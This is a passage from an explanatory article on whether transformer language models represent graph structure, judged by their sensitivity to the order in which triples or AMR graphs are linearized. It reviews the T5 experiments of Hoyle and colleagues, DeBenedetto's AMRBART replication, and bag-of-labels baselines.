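# Testing whether a language model represents the structure of its input by changing the order in which the input is written

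## Graphs, sets of facts and the many ways to write them as text

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its input is always a sequence of words or pieces of words, but many things people describe to it have no order of their own. A family tree or a railway map, for example, is a collection of items with connections between them, so anyone who describes one in a prompt has to choose an order.

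If a model builds an internal representation of the structure that a text describes, its output should stay the same when that structure is written in another order. Hoyle, Marasović and Smith (2020) proposed this criterion for models that turn graphs into sentences in *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation*, and called a model that meets it linearization-invariant. Testing for this is easy, but interpreting the result is harder. A model may be insensitive to order for reasons other than representing the structure. It may also make more mistakes when the order is unfamiliar, even if it does represent the structure.

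### Triples and graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In the graphs discussed here, each edge has a direction and usually a label. A triple is one such edge written as subject, relation and object, for example (Ned, fatherOf, Rod). The World Wide Web Consortium maintains a standard for data in this form, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). Its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples. A set has no order, so the standard lists the ordering of triples among the features of a document that are "not significant for its meaning".

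Hoyle and colleagues illustrate their input format with two facts, that Ned is the father of Rod and of Todd. One more fact makes a graph large enough to be useful:

```
(Ned, fatherOf, Rod)
(Ned, fatherOf, Todd)
(Maude, motherOf, Rod)
```

This graph has four nodes and three edges. Rod appears in two triples but is a single node, and two edges point to it. The three triples can be written in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, all of which describe the same family. Swapping "Ned" and "Rod" in the first line also keeps every word, but it changes the meaning by making Rod the father of Ned.

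Researchers who work with triple sets often take them from WebNLG. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset as 25,298 pairs of data and text, built on 9,674 distinct triple sets from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each input has between one and seven triples, so the largest inputs have 7! = 5,040 possible orders. In one example, three triples give the birth date, birthplace and occupation (fighter pilot) of John E. Blaha, and the matching one-sentence text mentions the birthplace before the date. About half of the test data covers subject areas that also occur in the training data, such as astronauts and airports, and the rest covers areas that do not, such as athletes and politicians. A later release has about 17,000 triple sets and 45,000 English texts, according to the dataset summary from GEM, a benchmark project for text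 generation.

### From a graph to a string

A linearization is a function l that writes a graph g as one string of text, x = l(g). *Neural AMR* (Konstas, Iyer and colleagues, 2017) splits this function into an order, which is a sequence of the graph's nodes and edges, and a rendering rule, which turns each element of that sequence into words or symbols. For the family graph, the order is one of the six above. A common rendering rule puts one special marker before every subject in the triples, another before every relation and a third before every object. *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule for WebNLG.

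The model receives x and estimates p(y | x), the probability of an output text y given that string. It does so word by word:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Hoyle and colleagues write the left-hand side as p(y | g), the probability of the text given the graph, but the graph appears on the right-hand side only through x. The model therefore receives the facts without anything l leaves out and with anything l adds, such as an arbitrary order. Most datasets give each graph in only one order, the canonical linearization, which the dataset's makers chose and which is usually the only order a model is trained on.

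Most studies of this kind score the output with BLEU, which counts how many sequences of one to four words the output shares with human-written reference texts. BLEU penalizes outputs that are too short and ranges from 0 to 100. It does not compare the output with the graph, so an accurate sentence can score low because its wording or word order differs from the references.

### AMR graphs and their bracketed notation

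The other common kind of input represents the meaning of a sentence. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) introduced Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), in which annotators record who does what to whom and leave out most of the grammar. "The boy destroyed the room" and "the destruction of the room by the boy" have the same AMR graph.

Formally, as *Structural Neural Encoders for AMR-to-text Generation* (2019) sets it out, an AMR graph has a set of nodes V, a set of labels L, a set of edges E ⊆ V × L × V, and one node in V that serves as the root. Each member of E is a triple again: a parent node, a label and a child node. Each node has an arbitrary name, or variable, and a concept. The concept is an English word, a special keyword or a numbered verb sense from a lexicon, so that want-01 stands for one particular sense of "want". Labels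 such as ARG0 and ARG1 mark the roles that go with the verb. For want-01, ARG0 is the one who wants and ARG1 is what they want. "The boy wants to go" then looks like this:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
      :ARG0 b))
```

A bracket opens a node, and the slash joins its variable to its concept. The second "b" has no concept after it because it refers to the boy already introduced, who is also the one going. Two edges arrive at this node, as they do at Rod in the family graph, so AMR researchers call it re-entrant. The brackets contain three edge triples, (w, ARG0, b), (w, ARG1, g) and (g, ARG0, b). Three more triples give the concepts of w, b and g, and another marks w as the top node.

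The notation is PENMAN, which is older than AMR. Goodman (2019), in *AMR Normalization for Fairer Evaluation*, explains that it suits any connected, directed graph without cycles that has labels on its nodes and edges and one distinguished top. Brackets inside brackets can only express a tree, in which every node except the top has exactly one parent. PENMAN gets beyond trees in two ways. A writer can repeat a variable, as with "b" above, and can turn an edge round by adding "-of" to its label. The second device allows the string to start from another node:

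```
(b / boy
   :ARG0-of (w / want-01
      :ARG1 (g / go-01
         :ARG0 b)))
```

To read this back, one drops the "-of" and swaps the two ends of the edge, so that (b, ARG0-of, w) becomes (w, ARG0, b). The three edges are the same as before. There is also freedom without any change of starting node. The branch for ARG1 can come first, and the full description of the boy can then stand inside it:

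```
(w / want-01
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
      :ARG0 (b / boy))
   :ARG0 b)
```

For one example graph Goodman counts 28 such strings, all with the same top.

*Penman* (Goodman, 2020) presents a software library that produces these variants, and research on order repeatedly uses two of its operations. "Rearrange" sorts the branches under each node and leaves the tree otherwise intact. "Reconfigure" discards the tree and builds a new one from the triples, so everything except the top node may move and edges may flip between ARG0 and ARG0-of.

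### What it means for a rewriting to lose nothing

Changing the order can test a model fairly only if the new string still contains the whole graph. A linearization l is recoverable if some procedure d can rebuild every graph g from its string, so that d(l(g)) = g apart from variable names. Bevilacqua, Blloshmi and Navigli (2021) call such linearizations "graph-isomorphic" in *One SPRING to Rule Them Both*.

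Hoyle and colleagues attach a slightly different condition to their criterion. They require that the original linearization be recoverable in principle from the alternative one. Taken literally, this means recovering the original string, not only the graph. The two requirements are equivalent if the original, canonical linearization l follows a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, because anyone who can rebuild the graph g from the new linearization l′(g) can then apply the rule to obtain l(g). W3C's *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group* explainer describes such a rule for RDF, which produces the same standard form whatever the order of the triples in the file.

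When people choose the order by hand, meeting one of the two requirements does not guarantee meeting the other. Goodman gives the example of "I swam in the pool today" and "Today I swam in the pool". Both sentences have the same graph, but an annotator is likely to write the location first for the first sentence and the time first for the second. Konstas and colleagues had found this tendency in the AMR corpus, where the order of some relations follows the order of words in the source sentence. The triples alone don't show which order the annotator used, so Goodman's library must record the layout separately to reproduce the original file.

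A test of structure should require only that the graph be recoverable. The stricter requirement would disqualify almost every reordering of a hand-annotated AMR graph because of information that belongs to the sentence, not the graph. That information still affects scores. In preliminary experiments, Bevilacqua and colleagues imposed a different edge order on AMR graphs and saw a large drop in scores for the generated text, which they attributed to the metrics' sensitivity to word order.

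Even by the looser standard, common ways of rewriting AMR graphs lose information, such as which node was the top. The string that starts from the boy has the same edges as the original, but its top is b instead of w. Banarescu and colleagues use the top to mark the focus of a sentence. With sing-01 at the top, the graph corresponds to "The boy from the college sang", and with the boy at the top, to "the college boy who sang". Goodman's example is the pair "the fast car is red" and "the red car is fast", whose graphs are identical apart from the choice of top. A rewriting that starts from a new node therefore lets a reader recover the edges, but it changes the top unless the string marks the old one in some other way.

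The identity of repeated nodes is easier to overlook. To shorten the input, Konstas and colleagues delete the variables and write the concept again wherever a variable recurs. After this step, and without the sense numbers, the example reads:

```
want :ARG0 boy :ARG1 ( go :ARG0 boy )
```

A graph in which one boy wants a different boy to go has two separate "boy" nodes, but it produces exactly this string too. Since two graphs share one string, no procedure d can exist. Konstas and colleagues acknowledge this loss but note that context often makes up for it in practice. *Modeling Graph Structure in Transformer for Better AMR-to-Text Generation* (2019) describes the same problem for a sentence with two mentions of "he", where nothing obvious in the string shows that both refer to the same person. Hoyle and colleagues also replaced variables in their AMR inputs, so graphs with re-entrant nodes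 are not strictly recoverable from those inputs.

Some systems guess at the lost information. The parser in *Neural Semantic Parsing by Character-based Translation* (2017) treats a duplicate node as a reference to the first one, which is correct if a boy wants to go himself but wrong if there are two boys. Numbering the nodes is safer. In *AMR Parsing as Sequence-to-Graph Transduction* (2019) every node has an index, and merging nodes with equal indices restores the graph. Bevilacqua and colleagues use numbered pointer symbols for the same purpose. *ConvAMR* (2017) measures the loss directly by linearizing a whole corpus, rebuilding the graphs from the strings and comparing them with the originals. Triple sets like those in WebNLG seldom leave it unclear whether two mentions are the same entity, because an entity's name serves as its identifier, so "Rod" in two triples refers to the same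 Rod.

### What a rewriting can change

Two strings for the same graph may differ in more than order. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models solve graph problems, separates three components of a written graph: the node labels, the syntax and the "computational structure". The computational structure consists of the data structure, such as a list of edges or a list of neighbours for each node, and the order of its entries.

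The family graph can illustrate all of these if we replace the names with numbers (1 for Ned, 2 for Rod, 3 for Todd, 4 for Maude) and both relations with "parent of".

| What changes | The graph as written |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | (1, 2), (1, 3), (4, 2) |
| Node labels: Ned and Rod trade numbers | (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 1) |
| Order of the edges | (4, 2), (1, 3), (1, 2) |
| Data structure: children listed by parent | 1: 2, 3; 4: 2 |
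| Syntax: the same edge list as JSON, a data format | {"edges": [[1, 2], [1, 3], [4, 2]]} |

The second row is a relabelling and the third is a reordering. Herbst and colleagues distinguish them because they affect how hard the text is to use in different ways. Finding Ned's children takes the same steps after a relabelling, only with different numbers, but may take more steps after a reordering. A sorted list keeps one parent's children together, while in a shuffled list they can be anywhere, so the search has to cover the whole list.

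Relabelling preserves meaning only where the labels are arbitrary. The variables in an AMR graph are arbitrary, and *AMR Parsing with Causal Hierarchical Attention and Pointers* (2023) gives the example of a two-node graph that means the same whether its nodes are a and b or n1 and n2. WebNLG's names are not arbitrary, so replacing "Ned" with "Homer" in a triple set changes the facts it states, even though the graph keeps the same shape.

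### Why order matters to a transformer and not to a graph neural network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list with information from other tokens through an operation called attention. Attention by itself does not depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. Designers therefore add information about the position of each token. Order also matters in models that write from left to right because each token draws only on the tokens before it.

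In the family graph, if (Maude, motherOf, Rod) comes last, the model computes its internal states for Ned and Todd with no information about Maude. If that triple comes first, both states can depend on Maude. The two orders therefore produce different internal states from the first layers on, whether or not the final answer differs. The order also changes the distances between tokens. Neighbouring nodes in an AMR graph can be far apart in the string, and adjacent tokens can belong to distant parts of the graph.

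A transformer cannot simply discard position, because it needs the order within a triple to distinguish (Ned, fatherOf, Rod) from (Rod, fatherOf, Ned). The order of the triples, however, should make no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the architecture does not encode which entities are connected, so the model has to retrieve the connections from the sequence. Herbst and colleagues note that a large enough network could in principle approximate a function that ignores the choice of labels and order, but the architecture does not guarantee that training will find one.

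Graph neural networks take another route. Their input is a table of connections, the adjacency matrix A, with one row and one column per node and a 1 wherever an edge runs from the row's node to the column's node. (Graphs with several relations need a table for each, or labels on the entries.) With the numbering used above, the matrix of the family graph is on the left:

```
      1 2 3 4            1 2 3 4
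  1   0 1 1 0        1   0 0 0 0
  2   0 0 0 0        2   1 0 1 0
  3   0 0 0 0        3   0 0 0 0
  4   0 1 0 0        4   1 0 0 0
```

Reordering the edges does not change this table. Filling in the three 1s in any of the six orders gives the same matrix, so the network cannot respond to the order. Relabelling does change the table. Swapping Ned's and Rod's numbers swaps the first two rows and the first two columns, which gives the matrix on the right. Mathematicians write this operation as PAPᵀ, where P is a matrix that encodes the swap. Multiplying by P on the left rearranges the rows, and multiplying by its transpose Pᵀ on the right rearranges the columns in the same way.

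A graph neural network f that gives one answer for the whole graph satisfies

f(PAPᵀ) = f(A)

for every possible renumbering P. In words, the answer is the same whatever numbers the nodes happen to have. This is permutation invariance. If the network gives one answer per node, the answers move along with the nodes, so that Ned's answer is the same whether he is number 1 or number 2. The usual design achieves this by having each node collect messages from its neighbours and combine them with an operation such as a sum, which comes out the same in any order.

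This invariance is built into the network's arithmetic, so it holds whether the weights are random or trained. A transformer has no such guarantee for the six orders of the family graph. If its answers agree across all six, this must be because of something it learned or because the answers depend on little of the input.

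## The argument for the test and the experiment that introduced it

The test came from a discovery about the AMR corpus. In 2017 Konstas and colleagues trained networks to turn AMR graphs into sentences and compared three ways of ordering the branches under each node. The networks scored 21.7 BLEU with the order human annotators chose, 20.8 with one random ranking of the edge labels for the whole dataset, and 20.3 with a different random ranking for each graph. Because the two random orders gave nearly the same score, Konstas and colleagues concluded that their models were "largely agnostic" to order.

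The annotators' order did slightly better than both, which made the researchers suspect that it contained information about the sentence that the graph itself lacks. To check, they compared the order of pairs of edges under the same parent with the order of the corresponding words in the sentence. For 57.6% of the pairs, the edge order never varied (the annotation tool always puts ARG0 before ARG1, for example), so it carried no information about any particular sentence. Where the edge order did vary, it matched the word order 70.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for unrelated orders. A network can therefore gain part of its score by copying the order of its input into its output, without determining how the parts of the graph connect.

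By 2020 the same doubt applied to a more successful kind of system. Ribeiro and colleagues took T5, a transformer Google had pretrained on a large amount of general text, and trained it further on AMR graphs written as strings. It scored 45.80 BLEU, compared with 34.10 for the best of the networks designed for graphs that they compared it with. T5 has no built-in invariance, so it was unclear whether it had learned to represent graphs or to use hints in how people write them down.

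Earlier experiments with shuffled inputs could not settle this. Konstas and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same kind of order, so the network trained on the annotators' order was never tested on any other. They showed that a network can learn the task without a consistent order, but not how much a network depends on a consistent order when it has one. Ribeiro and colleagues also shuffled the input in both training and testing, but they first removed the brackets and role markers, which left only a bag of labels with no structure to represent. To settle the question, an experiment has to keep the graph recoverable from the input and change the order between training and testing.

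### The criterion and the assumptions behind it

Hoyle and colleagues designed such an experiment. Their criterion concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to possible output sentences. If the model forms a representation of the graph g, they argue, these probabilities should be the same for the original linearization l and for any alternative l′ from which the original is recoverable:

p(y | l(g)) = p(y | l′(g)) for every sentence y

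They state the inference in one sentence, but deriving it requires two assumptions. The first is that the internal representation r(x) that the model computes from a string x depends only on the graph, so that r(l(g)) = r(l′(g)). The second is that the string affects the output only through this representation, so that p(y | x) = q(y | r(x)) for some function q. Together, these assumptions imply that p(y | l(g)) = p(y | l′(g)).

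In the family graph, for example, the triple about Maude might come first or last. If a model forms the same record of who is whose parent either way, and generates its sentence from that record alone, the triple's position cannot affect the sentence.

The test is convincing largely because of the recoverability condition. The new string still contains the whole graph, so missing information can't explain a failure. The test also separates two explanations for a high score. Hoyle and colleagues suspected that large models "may overfit" to the correlation between annotators' order and word order instead of developing a robust encoding of the graph. Changing the order removes the hints used by a model that relies on this correlation, but doesn't remove anything needed by a model that works from the graph. The test would be pointless for a graph neural network, which is invariant to order by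 design, but a transformer could pass or fail. Anyone who can run the model can test this without looking inside it.

### What follows from failing and from passing

A failed test leads to a conclusion by modus tollens, the rule that if A implies B and B is false, then A is false. If representing the graph implies invariance, a model that is not invariant does not represent the graph. This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the two assumptions. When a model fails, at least one of them is false for that model. Its internal representation changes with the order, its output depends on the order in addition to the representation, or both, and we can't tell from the test which is the case.

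Passing is weaker evidence, because invariance does not imply a representation. A model that ignores the connections between nodes altogether would also give the same answer in every order. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should count. Write R for "the model represents the graph":

P(R | pass) / P(not R | pass) = [P(pass | R) / P(pass | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

The left side is the odds that the model represents the graph after it has passed, and the last bracket is the odds beforehand. If a representation guarantees a pass, then P(pass | R) = 1, and the change in the odds depends only on how often models without a representation would also pass. A pass doubles the odds if half of them would, and multiplies the odds by twenty if one in twenty would. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of a representation when that model is less likely to be invariant on that task for some other reason.

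Hoyle and colleagues had the model write a sentence for each input and measured BLEU over the whole dataset, rather than comparing probabilities directly. A difference in BLEU proves that the probabilities changed, because a fixed search procedure given identical probabilities produces the same sentences and so the same score. Equal BLEU is weaker evidence that the probabilities stayed the same, since a model can write different sentences for two orders and get the same score.

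### The experiment with T5

Hoyle and colleagues used two datasets. The 2017 release of the AMR corpus has about 36,000 training graphs, with an average of 11.4 edges. WebNLG has about 18,000 training examples, with an average of only 3.0 triples, and its sentences are simpler. They trained a large version of T5 on AMR and a medium-sized one on WebNLG, where the larger version brought no benefit. T5 is now an old model, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and its scores don't show how those systems behave.

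T5 has two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder's internal state for each token can draw on tokens to the left and to the right. If T5 performs poorly on a new order, the reason cannot be that the states for earlier tokens lacked access to a fact that came later.

The AMR experiment had three conditions, all in PENMAN notation. The canonical linearization was the annotators' own. For the reconfigured one, Hoyle and colleagues used the "reconfigure" operation in Goodman's library, which leaves only the top node in place. For the randomized one, they built a new tree from the shuffled triples alone, so even the top node could change. Their example sentence calls a film a dream and says that, like dreams, it is both fascinating and disturbing. In the canonical string, "resemble" appears inside the description of the dream, while in the randomized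 string it comes first, as the top node. For WebNLG, they shuffled only the order of the triples and left each triple unchanged, which is a simpler and cleaner manipulation than the one for AMR.

They trained each model on the canonical linearization and then tested it on all the linearizations. They also trained further models on changed orders, giving every graph a new order in each pass through the training data (epoch). The BLEU scores are below. "Seen" refers to the half of the WebNLG test data whose subject areas occur in training, and "unseen" refers to the other half.

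| Input during testing | Canonical training | Reconfigured training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR, canonical | 43.52 | 43.08 | 40.90 |
| AMR, reconfigured | 33.27 | 41.13 | 40.33 |
| AMR, randomized | 22.89 | 31.00 | 39.80 |
| WebNLG seen, canonical | 62.56 | – | 62.55 |
| WebNLG seen, shuffled | 54.00 | – | 59.40 |
| WebNLG unseen, canonical | 44.73 | – | 45.09 |
| WebNLG unseen, shuffled | 39.23 | – | 42.35 |

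The AMR scores come from the development set, which researchers also use to choose settings during training, and the WebNLG scores come from the test sets. The scores are the same in the 2020 preprint by Hoyle and colleagues and in the version published in 2021 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The 2021 version also gives the percentage of the original score that remains, though its caption describes these percentages as decreases. The "53%" beside 22.89, for example, means that the model's score fell by 47%.

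With canonical training, the AMR model lost about 10 points on reconfigured graphs and more than 20 on randomized ones. Chance variation between training runs cannot explain this, because when Hoyle and colleagues repeated ordinary training five times on the full AMR data, the scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point. The WebNLG model lost less, 8.56 points on familiar subjects and 5.50 on unfamiliar ones, but its input also changed much less, since a set of three triples has only six orders and every triple remained intact.

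Hoyle and colleagues concluded that the models "are not linearization-invariant" and had failed to learn "robust implicit graph representations", even for WebNLG. Because they specified "robust", their conclusion is compatible with a model that builds a usable representation from strings in the familiar order and a worse one, or none, from other strings. The scores fit that reading, because a model that had learned only the annotators' ordering habits would be unlikely to keep three quarters of its score on reconfigured input.

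### Training on a new order in every epoch

Randomized training removed most of the dependence on order, as the right-hand columns of the table show. The AMR model scored 39.80 on randomized graphs, compared with 22.89 after canonical training, and the spread of its scores across the three kinds of input fell from 20.6 points to 1.1. However, it scored 2.6 points lower on canonical input than the canonical model did, and it learned somewhat more slowly. It took five epochs to reach 40 BLEU, while the canonical model took two and the reconfigured model three. Even on randomized input, it scored well above the graph-specific networks of the time.

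The models' tolerance did not extend far beyond the kinds of changes used in training. The model trained with reconfigured graphs handled them almost as well as canonical ones, but it lost 12 points when the graphs were randomized. A representation that depended only on the graph should have carried over to the new kind of string. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because randomizing also changes the top node, which contributes to the meaning.

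Models still scored higher on canonical input in every column, even when they had trained on random orders. On WebNLG this remaining gap was 3.15 points for seen subjects, larger than the gap on the more complex AMR graphs. Hoyle and colleagues found this notable because the models had not been learning to connect the annotators' order with the sentence. They suggested that pretraining on ordinary text had made T5 sensitive to input order and that later training had not removed this sensitivity. If so, the model tends to mention things in the order it reads them, so canonical input brings its output closer to the order of the reference sentence, which raises its BLEU score.

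Hoyle and colleagues found that canonical training fails to produce a robust representation, but they drew a more favourable conclusion from the retrained models, which they wrote suggest that pretrained transformers "can form a robust internal graph representation". The two conclusions are compatible, since the first describes what canonical training produced and the second what T5 is able to learn. However, they inferred the negative conclusion from models failing the test and the positive one from models coming close to passing it.

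The pass is also weaker evidence after this kind of training than it would have been before. Training on a new order in every epoch penalizes any dependence on order, so it pushes a model towards passing whether or not it represents the structure. In Bayes' rule, this raises P(pass | not R). The AMR model was accurate as well as stable, however, which favours the positive conclusion. Hoyle and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which AMR-to-text systems did much worse without the brackets that mark the structure. A model that ignored the connections would therefore probably not have reached 39.80 BLEU on AMR. The same reasoning gives less support for WebNLG, where a model can often guess the facts from the names and relations alone.

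### Restoring the original order as a training task

Hoyle and colleagues then used reordering as a training task. The model learned to write out the canonical version of a reconfigured or randomized graph, in alternation with the usual task of writing a sentence. They expected that the model would have to capture the structure better to do this, and that its sentences would improve as a result.

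With only 1,000 training graphs, the extra reordering task raised BLEU from 24.33 to about 28.3. It is hard to attribute that gain to knowledge of graphs, because restoring hidden words in the sentences, a task that involved no graphs, raised the score to 27.73. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the variation between training runs. With the full dataset, the reordering task made almost no difference (44.86 against 44.51).

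In a manual comparison of 100 outputs, there were three cases where the ordinary model reversed the roles in a relation and the model with the reordering task got them right. There were no cases of the opposite. For example, where the source said that a yield fell to 8.19% from 8.22%, the ordinary model wrote that it fell to 8.22% from 8.19%. Such errors are directly relevant to whether a model represents structure, but three cases are too few to establish a difference between the models.

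The reordering task also gave a loss for each graph, a number that grows as the model's reconstruction gets worse. This loss might indicate how well the model has encoded the graph, in which case a low loss should go together with an accurate sentence. To measure accuracy, Hoyle and colleagues used a separate program to parse each generated sentence back into an AMR graph. They then calculated the overlap between the two graphs, which they call M, on a scale from 0 to 1.

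The correlation between the loss and M was −0.35, so the loss accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Graphs that are difficult for any reason could produce such a correlation, so they also fitted a regression with other possible explanations. The candidates were the loss on the sentence itself, BLEU, the number of edges, the number of re-entrant nodes and the length of the reference sentence. A standard criterion for choosing among regressions, which penalizes each added variable, selected this one:

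M = 0.7590 − 0.0094 · log(reordering loss) − 0.0088 · log(sentence loss) + 0.0628 · BLEU/100 − 0.0021 · words

The reordering loss thus adds information that the other measures lack, and its coefficient is slightly larger than that of the sentence loss. The effect is small in absolute terms. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in the reordering loss goes with a decrease in M of about 0.02. With the full training data, the equation explained 27% of the variation in M. In a repeat with 1,000 training graphs, it explained only 6%, though the reordering loss remained a significant predictor.

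Unlike the invariance test, this evidence relates success on a task about structure to accuracy graph by graph. Its weakness is that the target, the canonical order, partly reflects the source sentence. A model can understand a graph perfectly and still fail to guess where an annotator put the time and the place, so some of the loss measures how predictable the annotator was. The result also applies only to models specially trained in reordering and does not show that an ordinary model encodes graphs the same way.

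### Whether the experiment meets its own condition

The argument from failure holds only if the original linearization can be recovered from the new one. The AMR half of the experiment does not fully meet this requirement, because of both the data preparation and the randomized condition.

Before training, Hoyle and colleagues replaced the variables with concepts and deleted the verb-sense numbers, as was common practice. *Improving AMR Parsing with Sequence-to-Sequence Pre-training* (2020) describes a similar procedure for the opposite task of turning sentences into graphs. Because that task has to produce a graph, a later step must restore the variables, which makes the lost information hard to overlook. A system that writes sentences has no such step, so nothing in its workflow shows that a graph has become ambiguous.

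The sentence about the film provides an example. After the replacement, its canonical string reads roughly as follows:

```
( and
   :op1 ( dream
      :ARG1 ( film :ARG0-of ( disturb ) )
      :ARG2-of ( resemble :ARG1 and ) )
   :op2 ( and
      :op1 ( fascinate :ARG0 film )
      :op2 disturb ) )
```

The graph has two nodes with the concept "and". The outer one joins the two halves of the sentence, and the inner one joins "fascinating" and "disturbing". In the original notation, the variable after "resemble" identifies the inner node. In this string, a bare "and" replaces that variable and could refer to either node, so the graph cannot be recovered. In one output, the model also described a long border as a "long-term" one, an error that Hoyle and colleagues attribute to the deletion of verb sense numbers.

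These losses affect all three AMR conditions, so they cannot by themselves explain why scores fall from one condition to the next, but they could contribute. When a string is ambiguous, a familiar layout may help a model guess which node is meant, and a new layout removes that help. An unknown part of the drop may therefore come from ambiguity rather than from a failure to represent the input's structure.

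Another problem with the randomized condition is that it can change the top node, which Banarescu and colleagues use to mark the focus of a sentence. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that the top "conveys structural information" and is often the main verb. But they argue that each randomized string is still a valid traversal of the graph, from which a model should be able to construct the sentence. That is true of the relations, but when the top is "resemble", the input doesn't indicate that the original sentence was organized around "and". The score of 22.89 therefore overstates the model's failure, and the reconfigured score of 33.27 is the better measure.

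Read literally, the condition requires the original order to be recoverable from the shuffled graph, and hardly any part of the experiment meets it. The published version notes that the canonical order of AMR graphs lacks "an explicit formal definition" and that recreating it may take guesswork, so a shuffled graph is not enough to recover it. If only the graph has to be recoverable, the WebNLG half easily meets the condition. Its loss of 8.56 points is the smallest of the headline results and the one to which the argument from failure applies most clearly.

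### A later check with milder changes

DeBenedetto (2024), in *Linearization Order Matters for AMR-to-Text Generation Input*, repeated the comparison for AMR and avoided two of these complications by keeping the original top and the direction of every edge. Only the order of the branches under each node varied. DeBenedetto considered the more drastic rewritings of Hoyle and colleagues unlikely to arise in practice, whereas the order of branches is lost whenever a program stores a graph as a set of triples.

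DeBenedetto mainly tested AMRBART, a 2022 system trained on AMR graphs in their canonical order and among the best at turning them into sentences. The test used the development set of AMR 3.0, the largest AMR corpus, and AMRBART received no further training. It scored 51.2 BLEU with the branches in their original order, 41.8 with them in random order and 33.7 with them reversed, 17.5 points below the original. When DeBenedetto converted each string to a graph and back without changing the order of branches, AMRBART scored 51.0, so the conversion itself caused almost none of the decline in scores.

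The reversed order is especially informative because it nearly satisfies even the strict form of the recoverability condition. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse the branches again and recover the original order, with all its hints about the sentence. AMRBART's score seems to have fallen roughly in proportion to how much of the familiar order was lost. A random order leaves, on average, half of all pairs of neighbouring branches in their original sequence, while a reversal leaves none, and the drop for the random order (9.4 points) was a little over half of the drop for the reversal.

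To separate the effect of an unfamiliar order from that of a less informative one, DeBenedetto also trained a small transformer from scratch on each order and tested it on all of them:

| Training order | Original | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Random | 12.3 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Reversed | 10.9 | 11.9 | 14.4 |
| All versions together | 14.3 | 13.6 | 14.0 |

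The scores are low because the model had no pretraining, but the pattern is clear. The model trained on reversed input did best on reversed input and lost 3.5 points on the original order, so familiarity explains much of the effect. The information in the order also matters. When training and testing matched, the model scored 16.0 with the original order, 14.4 with the reversed order and 12.1 with the random order. This ranking would be expected if the model was using the annotators' hints, because a reversed order still carries information about the sentence's word order and a random one does not. The ranking could also mean that a small model learns more easily from a consistent format. Konstas and colleagues' results are evidence against that being the full explanation, since one fixed random order gave them only half a point more than a different order for every graph.

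Training on all versions together brought the scores for the different orders to within 0.7 points of one another but lowered the score on the original order by 1.7 points. This agrees with Hoyle and colleagues' finding for T5. DeBenedetto also contrasted AMRBART's large drops with the small differences in Konstas and colleagues' study and suggested that newer systems had become more dependent on the corpus's order. The comparison is uncertain because Konstas and colleagues never tested a network on an order it had not trained on.

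DeBenedetto treated invariance as a requirement for systems that use AMR and drew no conclusion about internal representations. If a string and a set of triples are supposed to be equivalent, a system should not benefit from information that only the string contains. This requirement holds whatever the system represents internally, so it avoids the assumptions that Hoyle and colleagues' inference depends on. The removal of variable names is a complication here too. DeBenedetto removed them for the small model and did not specify whether AMRBART's input kept them.

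## The case that a model can pass without representing the structure

Researchers still treat insensitivity to order as a sign that a model understands graphs. *GraphSOS* (2025) reports that the performance of several language models fluctuates when only the order of nodes and edges changes. It concludes that these models do not process graphs well, since an ideal one "should maintain high performance regardless of the ordering". That standard requires both accuracy and stability, whereas the criterion of Hoyle and colleagues requires only stability, which a model can achieve while ignoring most of the graph.

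### What a stable answer can depend on

Let T be a set of triples, and let l_σ(T) be the string that lists them in the order σ. For simplicity, suppose the model gives one definite answer f(x) to each string x. It passes the test on T if f(l_σ(T)) is the same for every σ. We can then call this shared answer F(T) and write

f(l_σ(T)) = F(T) for every order σ

The function F takes a set as its input, so the answer depends only on which triples are in T. But it need not depend on everything about them. Let s be any summary of a set of triples, and let h be any rule that turns a summary into an answer. A model for which

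F(T) = h(s(T))

passes the test, because reordering the triples leaves the summary unchanged. The summary can be empty, in which case the model gives the same answer to every input. It can also be the bag of labels, which keeps the names and drops the connections:

```
(Ned, fatherOf, Rod)   ->   Ned, Rod, fatherOf
(Rod, fatherOf, Ned)   ->   Ned, Rod, fatherOf
```

A model that uses only the bag has to name the same person as the father in both cases, so it gets at least one wrong.

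With more triples, many more graphs can share the same bag. In the family graph with Ned, Maude, Rod and Todd, the bag contains Ned and Rod twice each, Todd and Maude once each, "fatherOf" twice and "motherOf" once. These labels fit 58 graphs, excluding those in which someone is their own parent. A model that uses only the bag passes the order test on all 58, but it gives them all the same description, which is correct for at most one of them.

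### Writing accurate sentences from a bag of labels

Ribeiro and colleagues found that on some widely used benchmarks, models that receive only an unordered bag of a graph's labels do almost as well as models that receive the whole graph, so low scores won't always expose them. The team trained two models from the smallest version of T5, with 60 million parameters, on input without brackets or role markers. One model received the labels in their proper order, which still showed which ones belonged together, and the other received only the unordered bag.

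| Dataset | BLEU, proper sequence | BLEU, bag of labels | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR | 36.83 | 15.56 | 42% |
| WebNLG | 63.41 | 61.54 | 97% |
| AGENDA | 19.86 | 19.08 | 96% |

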